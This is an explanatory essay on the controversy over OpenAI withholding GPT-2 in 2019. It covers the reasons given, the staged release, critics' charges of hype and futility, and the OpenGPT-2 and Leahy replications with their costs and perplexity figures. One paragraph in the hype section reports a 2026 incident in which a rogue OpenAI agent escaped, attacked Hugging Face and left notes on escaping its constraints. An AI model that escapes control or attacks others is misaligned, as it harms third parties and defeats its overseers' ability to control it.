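# Criticism of OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2, and the independent replications

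## What OpenAI withheld and the reasons it gave

GPT-2 is a family of four language models that OpenAI, an AI research company, announced on 14 February 2019. A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to the words that might come next in a text, and GPT-2 wrote more coherent prose than earlier ones. OpenAI published the smallest model and withheld the other three because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse. AI researchers normally put their finished models online for anyone to download, so the decision started a dispute. Some in the field thought it was a smart precaution and others thought it was a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). OpenAI released the larger models one at a time over the next nine months, and before it released the largest,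 outsiders had twice trained their own versions of it.

### How the models worked

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on a single task, predicting the next word of a text from all the words before it. During training, the program predicts the next word in a passage, then adjusts a very large set of internal numbers so that the actual next word would have been a little more likely. These numbers, called parameters or weights, set the strength of the connections between the network's artificial neurons and contain everything the model has learned.

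Releasing a model mostly means releasing its weights. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research, describes the usual upload as a file of code that defines the network's structure, plus a very long list of numbers, which are the weights. Anyone with both can run the model, but someone with only the code must pay to train the network again.

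Such a model continues a user's opening text by repeatedly picking a word from its own predictions and adding it to the text. The best-known sample from the announcement began with two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. GPT-2 continued them as a news report, giving the unicorns four horns each and making up an evolutionary biologist, Dr. Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. OpenAI acknowledged in the blog post that announced the models, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that it had chosen the samples by hand. On subjects common in the training text, such as Brexit or Miley Cyrus, about half of the attempts were reasonable. On technical subjects the model could do badly, and it sometimes repeated itself or described fires burning under water.

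In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper on GPT-2, Radford, Wu and colleagues explain that they wanted to train the model on web pages that some human had found worth reading, so they used the discussion site Reddit as a filter. They collected every outgoing link with at least three "karma", the score a post gets from other users' votes, which gave them 45 million links. After they had extracted the text, dropped duplicates and removed Wikipedia, slightly over 8 million documents remained, or 40 gigabytes of text. They named the collection WebText.

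Little else about GPT-2 was new. OpenAI called it "a direct scale-up" of its 2018 model GPT, with more than ten times the parameters and more than ten times the data. Both models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017 and that the field had since adopted. So a competent outsider who read the GPT-2 paper would find few unfamiliar ideas in it.

### Four sizes, and how to compare them

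The four GPT-2 models have two published sets of parameter counts. In the paper, Radford and colleagues reported 117 million, 345 million, 762 million and 1,542 million. OpenAI later acknowledged in the notes to its public code repository, *gpt-2*, that it had miscounted. The corrected counts are 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1,558 million, so the "117M" of early 2019 and the "124M" of later accounts are the same model. OpenAI still calls the largest model "1.5B", for 1.5 billion.

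| First announced as | Corrected size | Layers | Perplexity on LAMBADA | Perplexity on WikiText-103 | OpenAI released the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117M | 124M | 12 | 35.13 | 37.50 | February 2019 |
| 345M | 355M | 24 | 15.60 | 26.37 | May 2019 |
| 762M | 774M | 36 | 10.87 | 22.05 | August 2019 |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 48 | 8.63 | 17.48 | November 2019 |

Perplexity is the standard measure of how badly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. Take the probability that the model gave to each word that actually occurred, take the logarithms, average them, flip the sign, and undo the logarithm. Hugging Face's *Perplexity of fixed-length models*, from the documentation of a company that hosts AI models, has it as a formula, which for a text of *N* words amounts to

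$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that the model did as well, on average, as someone choosing blindly among ten equally likely words. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives the example of a language with only three words, red, green and blue. A model that gives each word a probability of one third scores exactly 3 on any text. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the others 0.1 each scores 1.89 on the text "red red red red blue", because it gave a high probability to four of the five words.

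LAMBADA, in the table, tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage that people can complete only if they have read the earlier sentences. The previous record was 99.8. WikiText-103 is a collection of Wikipedia articles, and the previous record on it was 18.3. These figures make it hard to say at what point a model becomes dangerous. The smallest GPT-2, which anyone could download on the first day, cut the LAMBADA record by almost two thirds, but its perplexity on WikiText-103 was about twice the previous record. The largest model beat that record by less than one point. Radford and colleagues report that undoing oddities in how the test sets format their text was enough by itself to lower GPT-2's perplexity by 2.5 to 5 points.

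Perplexity improves smoothly as the models grow, with no clear threshold between the model OpenAI released and the ones it withheld. OpenAI was worried about whether a page of output would convince a reader, and perplexity is only indirect evidence of that. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* gives two warnings that matter for judging the replications: a better perplexity does not guarantee better performance at a real task, and two models' scores are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary.

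### What went out and what stayed behind

On 14 February OpenAI published the paper, the weights of the 124M model, and code for sampling, which means generating text from a model word by word. It withheld the weights of the three larger models, its training code, and the WebText dataset.

OpenAI still published a fair amount that an imitator could use. The paper gives the number of layers and the width of each network, the vocabulary size (50,257 tokens), the maximum length of text the model can process at once (1,024 tokens) and the method for building the dataset. Shevlane points out that the public repository also held some of the code needed for training. OpenAI released the repository under a common open-source licence, with an added line asking people to use GPT-2 "responsibly" and to label what they made with it. The licence did not define "responsibly", and Shevlane knows of no attempt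 to enforce it.

Keeping a company's best model private drew comment in AI research, though it would not have in most industries, because researchers were expected to share their work. Researchers in universities and companies earn their standing through papers at a few large conferences, and Shevlane describes an informal rule that authors also post their code, which reviewers look on favourably. Other people can then use the code to rerun the experiment. For a very large model, however, this may take weeks and cost thousands of dollars or more, so the field expected authors to share the trained weights as well. With the weights, others can check that the model performs as its makers claim and build on it without paying to train it again.

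Some researchers already broke this rule. Those at Google and Facebook, for example, published work that used in-house datasets they did not share. OpenAI differed in citing danger to the public as its reason for withholding GPT-2. Under the existing arrangements, such danger played no particular role in what a researcher should post. Shevlane, who studied attempts to change this, knew of none before 2019.

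### The reasons in OpenAI's post, and some that were not in it

OpenAI listed four misuses that it could foresee: misleading news articles, impersonation of other people online, automated production of abusive or faked social media posts, and automated spam and phishing (messages that trick people into handing over passwords or money). People could already do all of these without a language model, but OpenAI argued that such models, together with earlier work on synthetic images, audio and video, were making it cheaper to generate fake content and run disinformation campaigns. The evidence in the post consisted of samples of the model's output and one demonstration, in which OpenAI had trained GPT-2 further on Amazon reviews so that it could write reviews with a chosen star rating. This showed that misuse was possible, but not how common it would be or how much more a spammer could do with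 the 1.5B model than with the 124M one.

OpenAI's second reason came from its 2018 charter, a short statement of its operating principles. OpenAI wrote there that it published most of its research at the time but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It quoted this line in the February post and said that GPT-2 might be the beginning of such concerns.

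OpenAI also called the decision an experiment, and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It wanted AI researchers to start working out when a result is too risky to publish in full, as people in biotechnology and computer security had long been doing, and offered GPT-2 as a case to debate. This purpose was separate from preventing misuse. If GPT-2 had turned out to be harmless, withholding it would have been no use as a precaution, but it could still have been useful practice for handling a dangerous model later. Much of the dispute that followed comes from critics judging the decision by one of these purposes while its defenders had the other in mind.

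OpenAI acknowledged in the same post that some researchers had the technical capacity to reproduce its results and publish them. It claimed only that withholding the weights would limit the number of organisations able to do so at first, and would give the field more time to discuss the consequences. The case for withholding therefore depended on a delay rather than permanent secrecy, and a replication weakens it to the degree that it came quickly, cheaply, or from people with no special resources.

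Early in 2018, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report by a group of academics and OpenAI staff, raised the question of whether researchers should withhold or delay some findings for security reasons. It also warned that limiting the spread of AI software would probably be hard, since others often reproduce a new algorithm within days or weeks. GPT-2 was in development that year. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane interviewed and gave the pseudonym Cameron, remembered people saying that the company should not release it before the American midterm elections in November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron used the model in an airport to generate fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, found that it had become very good, and posted samples for colleagues, who grew more alarmed.

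In these interviews, staff gave two further motives that the public post left out or only hinted at. The first was to take a stance by departing from the default. Cameron said OpenAI thought that publication habits would have to change within about five years and that somebody should begin while the stakes were low. A second member of staff agreed that there was "some symbolism" in it. The second motive arose from a post that Google researchers had published in January 2019 about a related design, Transformer-XL. They named writing long, realistic articles among its exciting applications. Cameron concluded that others were about to start talking about the subject and that OpenAI should try to frame it first.

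These are insiders' recollections, at least some of them from a year or more afterwards, and Shevlane had no free access to the company's internal deliberations. But OpenAI had been accused of staging a publicity stunt and had little to gain by saying that symbolism and timing had played a part, which is some reason to believe it. The recollections also make the simplest version of the accusation less plausible, since by this account the staff were worried about the samples for months before there was any announcement to promote.

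### Staged release, February to November 2019

In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. To Shevlane, the arrangement looked at first like a partial release, with the big models simply held back. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in a May update, defining it as "the gradual release of a family of models over time". The pauses between models were to give people time to study them, discuss their implications and see what each release had led to. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), a survey of ways to release AI systems, uses GPT-2 as its example of staged release and describes the pauses as time to watch malicious actors and research possible harms.

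In the May update, OpenAI judged the risk from the 355M model to be higher than that from the 124M model but substantially lower than that from the 1.5B model. It also believed that many groups could already train a model as capable as the 355M one, and this "evolving replication landscape" influenced its release decision.

The main dates, with the two replications among them, are these:

- **14 February 2019.** OpenAI announces GPT-2 and releases the 124M model.
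- **May 2019.** OpenAI releases the 355M model and a large set of sample outputs from all four sizes. It starts to share the 774M and 1.5B models privately with partners in AI and security research.
- **Early June 2019.** Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, is at work on a copy of the largest model, which he describes in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*.
- **20 August 2019.** OpenAI releases the 774M model. It plans to release the largest one "in a few months", unless its partners' findings or misuse of the 774M model change its mind.
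- **Between 20 August and 5 November 2019.** Two master's students at Brown University publish the weights of their own 1.5B model, together with an account of the work, *OpenGPT-2*.
- **5 November 2019.** OpenAI releases the weights of its own 1.5B model. By then other organisations had released larger language models, and OpenAI explained that it had kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete staged release to study. The trade site ADTmag reported the release the same day, in ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019).

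## The researchers' objections and OpenAI's replies

According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, GPT-2 was the first known case of a major research organisation keeping AI work secret for safety reasons. Researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger to get attention and damaging open science, and that withholding the model was pointless because others would soon build it. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research and teaching group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), he described the reaction of academics who work on language as "largely (but not exclusively) negative".

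### The charge of hype

Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor who also directed machine-learning research at Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet (The Lowdown Blog, *AI researchers debate ethics of sharing*, 2019). In a Twitter exchange with Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, she accused the company of using danger as clickbait. Clark answered that people might use the technology to impersonate others or fabricate news. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the neural-network library Keras, called the announcement an irresponsible publicity stunt that exploited fear.

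Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, made the case at greater length in a February 2019 essay, *OpenAI Trains Language Model, Mass Hysteria Ensues*, which Zeus News reproduces. Training big language models had already become the field's main activity, and two well-known ones, ELMo and Google's BERT, had come out in 2018 and were both public. Lipton thought GPT-2 was good work, but that it continued in the same direction as the rest of the field and that any of dozens of equally strong labs might have produced it within a month or two. He also thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated the coverage, since the big stories appeared at the same time as its blog post. He cited an earlier case in which OpenAI had got into the New York Times with the unsurprising finding that a program trained on the wrong objective learns the wrong behaviour. Still, he found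 it plausible that the staff were genuinely concerned when they saw the fake articles the model could write.

He was right that the methods were ordinary, but a system built by ordinary methods can still do something new. Shevlane quotes a researcher's sarcastic tweet about GPT-2 beating the WikiText-103 record by 0.8 points of perplexity: "So it's dangerous now." The figure is correct, but GPT-2 also beat the LAMBADA record by a wide margin. Howard thought the "nothing to see here" response missed the point because academics reward new techniques, while everyone else cares about what a system can do. He said every layperson he had spoken to was amazed. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, called a headline about an AI "too dangerous to release" overwrought, but she also called the model's text "astoundingly humanlike".

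In a tweet that The Next Web reprinted, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked that every new human can also spread fake news, and asked whether we should stop making babies. The comparison leaves out how much text a model can produce. In an interview on the day of the announcement, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up*, OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage said GPT-2 was impressive partly because it could produce coherent text at a superhuman rate.

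The complaint about the press is better supported. Matt Gardner, a researcher in natural language processing, tweeted that journalists had seen the large model in advance, under an agreement to publish on the same day, while no researcher he knew of had. "Yes, they intentionally blew it up," he wrote. Such embargoes are normal, as The Next Web pointed out, but the email to journalists was half about GPT-2 and half about the ethics of releasing AI models in general, and the resulting headlines mixed the two. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, objected that outsiders could not tell how advanced or how frightening the model was. OpenAI had published a bullet-point list of risks, which the EFF considered nothing like a rigorous assessment.

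OpenAI later explained that it had not meant to present GPT-2 as known to be dangerous. It had been unsure that the model was safe, and was concerned about text generators in general. But it did mean to lead with the risk. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Clark compared GPT-2 to a lawn mower that sometimes drips oil on the grass. He said most manufacturers would not open their press campaign with the leak, but "that's sort of what we did here". He knew that journalists thought the risks of AI were under-covered, and hoped that giving them a story about one would lead to a better discussion. Lipton's suspicion about the rollout was therefore largely correct, by OpenAI's own account on the first day, though this does not settle whether the worry behind it was sincere.

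The staff Shevlane interviewed said that it was, and that they had also wanted to set a precedent and frame the subject before Google did. Cameron, the senior member of OpenAI, added that they had expected a bad reception: "we weren't naive about how badly this would pan out". Looking back, Cameron considered the reaction an achievement, because companies now had to think about bad press before they released a model. This sounds more like an attempt to change the field than to sell GPT-2, though attention also helps a lab hire and raise money.

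Shevlane also offers an explanation of why so many researchers took the warning as a boast. To justify withholding a model, a lab has to argue that the model can do something risky that other available models cannot. But scientists also earn credit for new and powerful abilities, so a claim of risk is also a claim to a breakthrough. University researchers already resented the industry labs for marketing their papers better and collecting an outsized share of the citations. And because progress in AI comes in small steps spread over many papers, any lab that singles out its own step seems to be taking credit for other people's work. If Shevlane is right, researchers would have reacted in much the same way whether the warning was sincere or cynical, so their reaction is weak evidence of which it was. An outside assessment of the model, of the kind the EFF wanted, would have been better evidence.

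Clark, one of the people responsible for the decision, has since conceded part of the criticism. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a retrospective he wrote after moving to the rival lab Anthropic. Clark still expected the forecast harms to arrive eventually, but admitted that "we have a poor record" of judging when, on what scale and how severely. He called this a big problem when people use imagined future risks to justify present policy.

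OpenAI went further in a 2025 post on its approach to safety, writing that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to its apparent power because it believed that artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at all mental work, would arrive in a sudden jump. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage, who had by then left the company, rejected this history. He said that none of the caution had rested on expecting a jump, and that many security experts had thanked OpenAI for it. In an interview on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, he had said that the evidence increasingly pointed to "a more sort of gradual world", which supports his account.

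People were still accusing AI labs of hype in 2026. In April, surprisetalk, a user of the programmers' forum Hacker News, posted a 2019 article about GPT-2, and another user listed the model first among the things OpenAI had overhyped. When GPT-2 came up there again in June, one commenter thought caution had been more reasonable in 2019 than in 2026, because nobody in 2019 knew what fluent machine text would lead to. The same commenter called the warnings about Mythos, a newer model from Anthropic, a marketing gimmick. Someone replied by asking what a lab could publish that people would accept as genuine.

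These forum comments show only that people still make this argument. It is a poor argument about current models. In July 2026 a rogue OpenAI agent escaped and attacked Hugging Face, and Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* quotes a Reuters report that an agent had left notes on how to escape the company's constraints. Whether OpenAI oversold GPT-2 seven years earlier has no bearing on these incidents.

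### The cost to open science

Several days after the announcement, the podcast This Week in Machine Learning and AI (TWIML) hosted a live panel of OpenAI staff and their critics, *Dissecting the Controversy around OpenAI's New Language Model*. Anandkumar argued there that withholding the model would hurt students and academics in marginalised communities, who have the least access to computing power, and would do little to stop malicious groups from copying it. Students who can't train their own version, as a well-funded lab can, depend on someone else sharing the weights. In a blog post, she accused OpenAI of using its influence to make research "more closed and inaccessible".

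The EFF was more worried about the example OpenAI was setting. Google had released BERT in full less than six months earlier, and other researchers had already built a great deal on it. Private labs have commercial reasons to keep code and data to themselves, and the EFF thought the custom of openness pushed them to publish anyway. If a respected lab excused itself from that custom, others might follow, and the field could come to resemble an arms race between large companies. The EFF asked OpenAI to at least give academics the full model.

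On the panel, Brundage and his colleague Amanda Askell replied that OpenAI was being cautious because it was not highly confident that people would do more good than harm with the model. This put the burden of proof on those who favored release, whereas the EFF wanted openness to be the default. Much of the disagreement was about who had to prove their case, since in February 2019 nobody had enough evidence to do so for either side. Brundage returned to the issue in 2025, objecting that OpenAI, in a new post, seemed to demand overwhelming evidence of imminent danger before anyone could hold a model back.

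Brundage also said in the 80,000 Hours interview that OpenAI had announced its reason openly to encourage debate and establish an explicit norm for AI labs. Askell added that people who disagreed could at least see how OpenAI had reached its decision. This openness is a fair answer to anyone who suspected a hidden motive, but it doesn't help students who need the weights.

Askell and Brundage suggested that OpenAI might give vetted researchers and companies access through a partnership programme, and OpenAI began sharing the larger models with partners in May. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, credited this arrangement with reducing one problem of closed publication, that it favours large institutions over small ones, though only the institutions OpenAI picked could benefit. Shevlane found that OpenAI chose containing the model over giving researchers access when the two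 conflicted, and that it relied more on watching for real misuse than on outside researchers' study of the model. Many of these researchers objected because they thought they were well placed to find its dangers. The makers of Grover, a similar model for generating fake news, were less restrictive and gave their largest version to researchers who asked by email.

### Whether withholding could achieve anything

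Lipton asked what OpenAI achieved by withholding GPT-2 if dozens of labs could build the same thing. Anandkumar made the same point on the panel, adding that OpenAI's paper and blog post would help anyone who tried.

Howard estimated the cost of training GPT-2 from the hardware used for the first GPT, which OpenAI had trained on 8 graphics processors (GPUs) in a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many parameters, so he assumed it would need 80 GPUs for a month. A rented server with 8 GPUs cost $7.34 an hour, or about $5,300 a month, so ten servers would cost roughly $50,000. Trial and error might double that. Alternatively, someone could buy a machine with 8 GPUs for about $20,000 and train the model in ten months.

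Howard concluded from this that another organisation would probably need at least a couple of months, which would give people some time to prepare. He thought the most likely misuse was a foreign government expanding its disinformation campaigns. He also saw that a price of $100,000 would be easy for a government to pay but too high for small organisations that might help with the defence.

A reader commenting on Lipton's essay reminded him that OpenAI had answered the objection in its February post, where it claimed only to be buying time for discussion. Lipton replied that attempting to address a question is different from convincingly answering it. He wrote that the media blitz was unwarranted, that withholding this particular model achieved nothing, and that a publicity stunt was the wrong way to begin a serious discussion of misuse. He gave no further argument for the second point, the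 only one about futility. Shevlane later estimated that the delay lasted about four to seven months, so OpenAI did get some time.

The EFF doubted that delaying publication would help. OpenAI had called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a computer security term for reporting a flaw privately to a program's maker and publishing it once the maker has fixed it. Fake news has no equivalent maker who can issue a fix, and OpenAI had set no date for publication. The EFF expected the risk to grow in the meantime, as powerful institutions built their own models and the public remained unaware of what those models could do.

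Howard drew the opposite conclusion from computer security. He compared releasing a dangerous tool without warning to a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before anyone has had time to prepare. The comparison also weakens the EFF's argument, because publishing the model helps defenders less if nobody can issue a repair. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) similarly concludes that openness probably brings smaller security benefits in AI than in computer security.

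Some discussion took place in the time OpenAI gained. In early March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include AI companies, co-hosted a dinner to discuss whether researchers should review work for risks before publishing it. Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley (2019), in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, write that the GPT-2 decision inspired the event. The dinner was a start on the discussion OpenAI wanted, but it did not provide a defence against spam.

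The charges of hype and futility are consistent with each other. If GPT-2 was a routine advance, other labs could make it too, and withholding it would do little. But neither charge shows that the model was harmless. Lipton had considered machine-written text a risk since 2015, when he trained a network to fake product reviews in the style of particular reviewers. If a model is both dangerous and easy to rebuild, that is a reason to warn people sooner, even if it is a poor reason for secrecy. A critic would be inconsistent only in calling the threat imaginary while also demanding the model to build defences against it. Anandkumar avoided this by saying that withholding the model would not help even if there was a threat.

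OpenAI's position also had some tension in it. The company needed GPT-2 to be ahead of what others had to justify withholding it, and needed others to be close behind to justify the alarm. Both can be true for a few months, so the decision makes sense as a short delay but is hard to defend as a longer one.

### Two essays and an undecided expert

The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, published essays on both sides in 2019. Hugh Zhang, one of its editors and a researcher at Stanford, argued for release in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as doctored photographs, and argued that public awareness protects people only from the deceptive kind. In his view, Stalin could erase his enemies from photographs because few people knew that this was possible, whereas Photoshop has done little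 harm because everyone knows about it. Zhang expected people to grow sceptical of machine-written text in the same way.

This is a good argument for telling the public what GPT-2 could do, which OpenAI's noisy announcement had already done, but a weaker one for releasing the weights. Zhang answered that people build things with open models, and that these reach far more people than a research blog does. He also thought that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough to misuse directly, and pointed out that the unicorns in one sample have one horn in one sentence and four in the next. But he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. After one of GPT-2's creators told him, he added a correction saying that the real ones were much closer to the hand-picked stories. Zhang would have accepted a short delay if OpenAI had committed to a release date.

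Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. He was most worried about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support. Fake comments about net neutrality sent to the Federal Communications Commission had been recognizable because they used almost the same format, and a model like GPT-2 could make each one different. He did not think the public could adapt as it had to Photoshop, because people rely on language for almost everything they tell each other. He argued that verifying that every website user is human would threaten anonymity, while trusting only people one knows would produce echo chambers.

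Zelikman conceded that someone would probably put a similar model online within a few months, and that the governments and corporations with the most to gain could build their own. He hoped lawmakers would use that time, but he did not think the law would have caught up after any particular length of delay. He most valued the debate OpenAI had started, and he headed one part of his essay "Legislation Needs Hype", defending the publicity that Lipton had attacked. He also quoted Nick Cammarata of OpenAI, who supported the decision but was sad about the tinkerers who could have built new applications on GPT-2.

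Howard was undecided about whether OpenAI should have released the model, writing, "Frankly, I don't know." He was sure that people would use such a model maliciously, and that releasing it would make this happen sooner. But he thought the only practical defence was to use the same tools to identify and counter disinformation, and that this would work best with many people taking part. He argued that withholding the model would leave fewer defences, and less understanding among the people it affected.

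## Could outsiders rebuild the model?

OpenAI and its critics agreed that other people could rebuild GPT-2, but in February 2019 nobody knew how much skill, money and time it would take. An assistant professor at New York University told the press that a single person with enough computing power could do it "within a month or two", as Shevlane records. Connor Leahy came close to testing this claim when he worked alone, mostly in April and May, with at least as much hardware as OpenAI had used. His 1.5B model predicted text worse than the 124M model OpenAI had released in February. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, the two students at Brown University, got much closer to the original and published their weights on 22 August, a little over six months after OpenAI's announcement.

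### Leahy's model

Leahy was an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich who had taught himself machine learning in his free time. He had never used a transformer or a TPU, Google's chip for training neural networks. He estimated in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours on the project and €600 to €800 of his own money, which paid for building the dataset, testing the code and running experiments. The final training took about a week on a "pod", a large group of linked TPUs that Google lent him for free.

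He told Shevlane that the code OpenAI had published was "basically 80% of what you need". It defined the structure of the network, and he wrote the code that read the data and trained the model. He spent much of his time on ordinary engineering problems. For example, Google's documentation described a way to link several TPUs, but after hours of looking for his mistake, he found that Google had never implemented it.

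He had to collect the training text himself because OpenAI had not released WebText. His Reddit links were newer than OpenAI's, and he extracted text from web pages with only one of the two programs OpenAI had used. He guessed that OpenAI had joined the documents end to end with a marker between them. He also changed the training so that, 70% of the time, the model trained only on texts of at least 512 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

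Leahy also changed the optimizer, the rule that turns the model's errors into small adjustments of its weights. He assumed that OpenAI had used Adam, a common optimizer that keeps two running averages for every weight. With Adam, a model with 1.5 billion weights needs room for at least 4.5 billion numbers during training, and Leahy could not fit them on his TPUs. He used Adafactor instead, which saves memory by storing a compressed summary of these averages.

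Leahy also had to guess the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the model is. If the rate is too high, the model never settles, and if it is too low, the model learns very slowly. Researchers usually change it on a schedule as training goes on. Radford and colleagues tuned the rate by hand for each of their four models, but Leahy did not know what schedule they had followed. He was not sure how they had used dropout either, a technique that switches off random parts of the network during training so that it relies less on memorised text.

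Leahy announced his replication before he had measured it properly. He later explained in an *Addendum* that he had relied on his hardware matching OpenAI's and his code following the paper closely. His own measurements were wrong because he had let training text mix with test text and had used metrics whose mathematics he didn't understand. Mixing the texts inflates a model's scores, since the model has already been trained on some of the answers. The samples he had posted came from a version of the model about halfway through its training.

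OpenAI then helped him get reliable scores. The table compares them with the perplexities in the GPT-2 paper. Lower perplexity is better. WikiText2 is a small collection of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank consists mostly of newspaper text.

| Test | Leahy's 1.5B | OpenAI's 124M (paper) | OpenAI's 1.5B (paper) | OpenAI's 1.5B (as Leahy quotes it) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMBADA | 109.47 | 35.13 | 8.63 | 8.63 |
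| WikiText2 | 43.79 | 29.41 | 18.34 | 18.67 |
| Penn Treebank | 202.29 | 65.85 | 35.76 | 36.51 |

The figures Leahy quotes for OpenAI's model match the paper exactly on LAMBADA and are about 2% higher on the other two tests. This difference is trivial compared with the gap between his model and OpenAI's.

Perplexity is easier to picture as a probability. One divided by the perplexity is the average probability that the model gave to the correct word, so on LAMBADA:

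$$\frac{1}{8.63}\approx 11.6\%\qquad\qquad \frac{1}{109.47}\approx 0.9\%$$

On LAMBADA, OpenAI's largest model gave the right word an average probability of about one in nine. Leahy's gave it about one in 109, nearly 13 times less, which was worse than both OpenAI's 124M model (2.8%) and the record before GPT-2 (one in 99.8). These are geometric averages, so a few words given almost no probability can lower them a lot. The gap is smaller on WikiText2, where OpenAI's largest model averaged 5.4% and Leahy's 2.3%.

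Leahy had changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which change made the model worse. Rowan Zellers, who led the work on the fake-news model Grover, told Shevlane that Leahy had got nearly everything right but had used too little data and probably missed some optimizer settings. Zellers thought another month and more money would have produced a far better model. Leahy believed he had found the faults and could easily fix them, but by then he had decided not to release the model, so he left them alone.

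Leahy's failure also makes it harder to say how many others succeeded, because he had sincerely believed that he had replicated GPT‑2. OpenAI wrote on 20 August that it had spoken with "more than five groups who have replicated GPT‑2", but gave no scores. There may also have been groups OpenAI never heard about. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) admit in their November report on the staged release, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, that they were largely unable to find out how far other people's replications had got.

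### OpenGPT-2

Gokaslan and Cohen had no experience with language models either, though they wrote up the project with two Brown faculty members, Ellie Pavlick and Stefanie Tellex. *OpenGPT-2* describes how they built their imitation of WebText, starting from a scraping program that someone else had put online.

They took links with more than three up-votes from a public archive of Reddit posts, and dropped Wikipedia pages and files such as videos and PDFs. They extracted the text of the remaining pages and used a language-recognition program to keep only those in English. To remove near-duplicates, they turned each document into a set of short overlapping sequences and threw out documents whose sets were more than 50% similar. Checking every pair among 8 million documents would take about 32 trillion comparisons, so they used locality-sensitive hashing, which sorts similar documents into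 groups so that only documents in the same group need to be compared. Finally, they removed documents shorter than 128 tokens because these tended to be less coherent.

They published the dataset as OpenWebText. It has about 8.01 million documents and 9 billion tokens, according to a training guide on Mintlify, a site that hosts software documentation. That makes it about as large as WebText, but the document lengths differ. OpenAI later published a sample of 260,000 WebText documents, which ranged from 40 to 1,024 tokens. OpenWebText has a higher minimum and no maximum.

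The students adapted Grover's code for training. It came out in late May, after Leahy had done most of his work. They changed the training objective to match GPT-2's and kept nearly all of Grover's other settings. Those settings came from researchers who had already trained a model of about this size on a similar amount of text, so the students had to guess far less than Leahy did. This is probably the main reason they succeeded. Having enough computing power for ten attempts, each with a slightly different approach, doesn't explain their success, because Gokaslan told Shevlane that the first attempt turned out best.

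OpenAI's decision to keep its training code back therefore did slow people down, until another lab published code that would do the same job.

Gokaslan and Cohen reported perplexities similar to OpenAI's on most datasets. Shevlane describes their scores as generally slightly worse than those of OpenAI's 1.5B model and better than those of the 774M one. Those two models score similarly on LAMBADA and WikiText-103. The students tried several times to ask the GPT-2 paper's authors how they had evaluated the model, but never got an answer. OpenAI's Miles Brundage told WIRED that, based on the students' figures, their model seemed slightly weaker than the original, and that nobody had yet had time to test it properly. In an informal trial, WIRED gave the students' model the opening "The problem with America is". It wrote that "we're all imprisoned in our own set of lies" and praised Donald Trump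 a few sentences later. The magazine found the text similar to what it had seen from OpenAI's withheld model, including the nonsensical leaps.

### Why Google paid

Both projects used free computing from the TensorFlow Research Cloud, a Google programme that lends TPUs to researchers. Leahy joined it without giving any details of his project. The first TPUs he received had too little memory for a 1.5B model, and he had more or less given up when the programme's staff emailed to ask for feedback. He sent detailed comments and mentioned that he was trying to build GPT-2 but would need a whole TPU pod, and they offered him one.

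Gokaslan and Cohen applied through the programme's website without success, then found someone at Brown who knew the programme's head. By then Leahy's announcement had drawn a lot of attention, and Google's staff asked the students to release their model quietly.

Leahy suspected that somebody at Google found it all very funny. Gokaslan had a better explanation: "GPT-2 was really good marketing for their TPUs." Programmers have to tailor the code for a large model to one kind of chip, so anyone who builds on a model trained on TPUs will find it easiest to keep renting TPUs from Google. For a while, training a model of this size was much easier on TPUs than on anything else. NVIDIA, which sells the rival GPUs, published its own code for training such models in August 2019. OpenAI was trying to slow the spread of these models while two much larger companies had a commercial reason to speed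 it up.

### What a training run cost

The published cost estimates run from under $10,000 to $500,000, largely because they count different things. Leahy valued his free TPU time at around $43,000. Gokaslan and Cohen first put the cost of their project at $500,000, the value of all the computing used for their ten models. A reader asked whether the "you can too" in their post's title meant people with $500,000 to spare. The pair thought the figure misleading and replaced it with $50,000, the price of one run. Gokaslan thought that someone willing to wait more than a month could train a model for under $10,000, as long as they didn't experiment.

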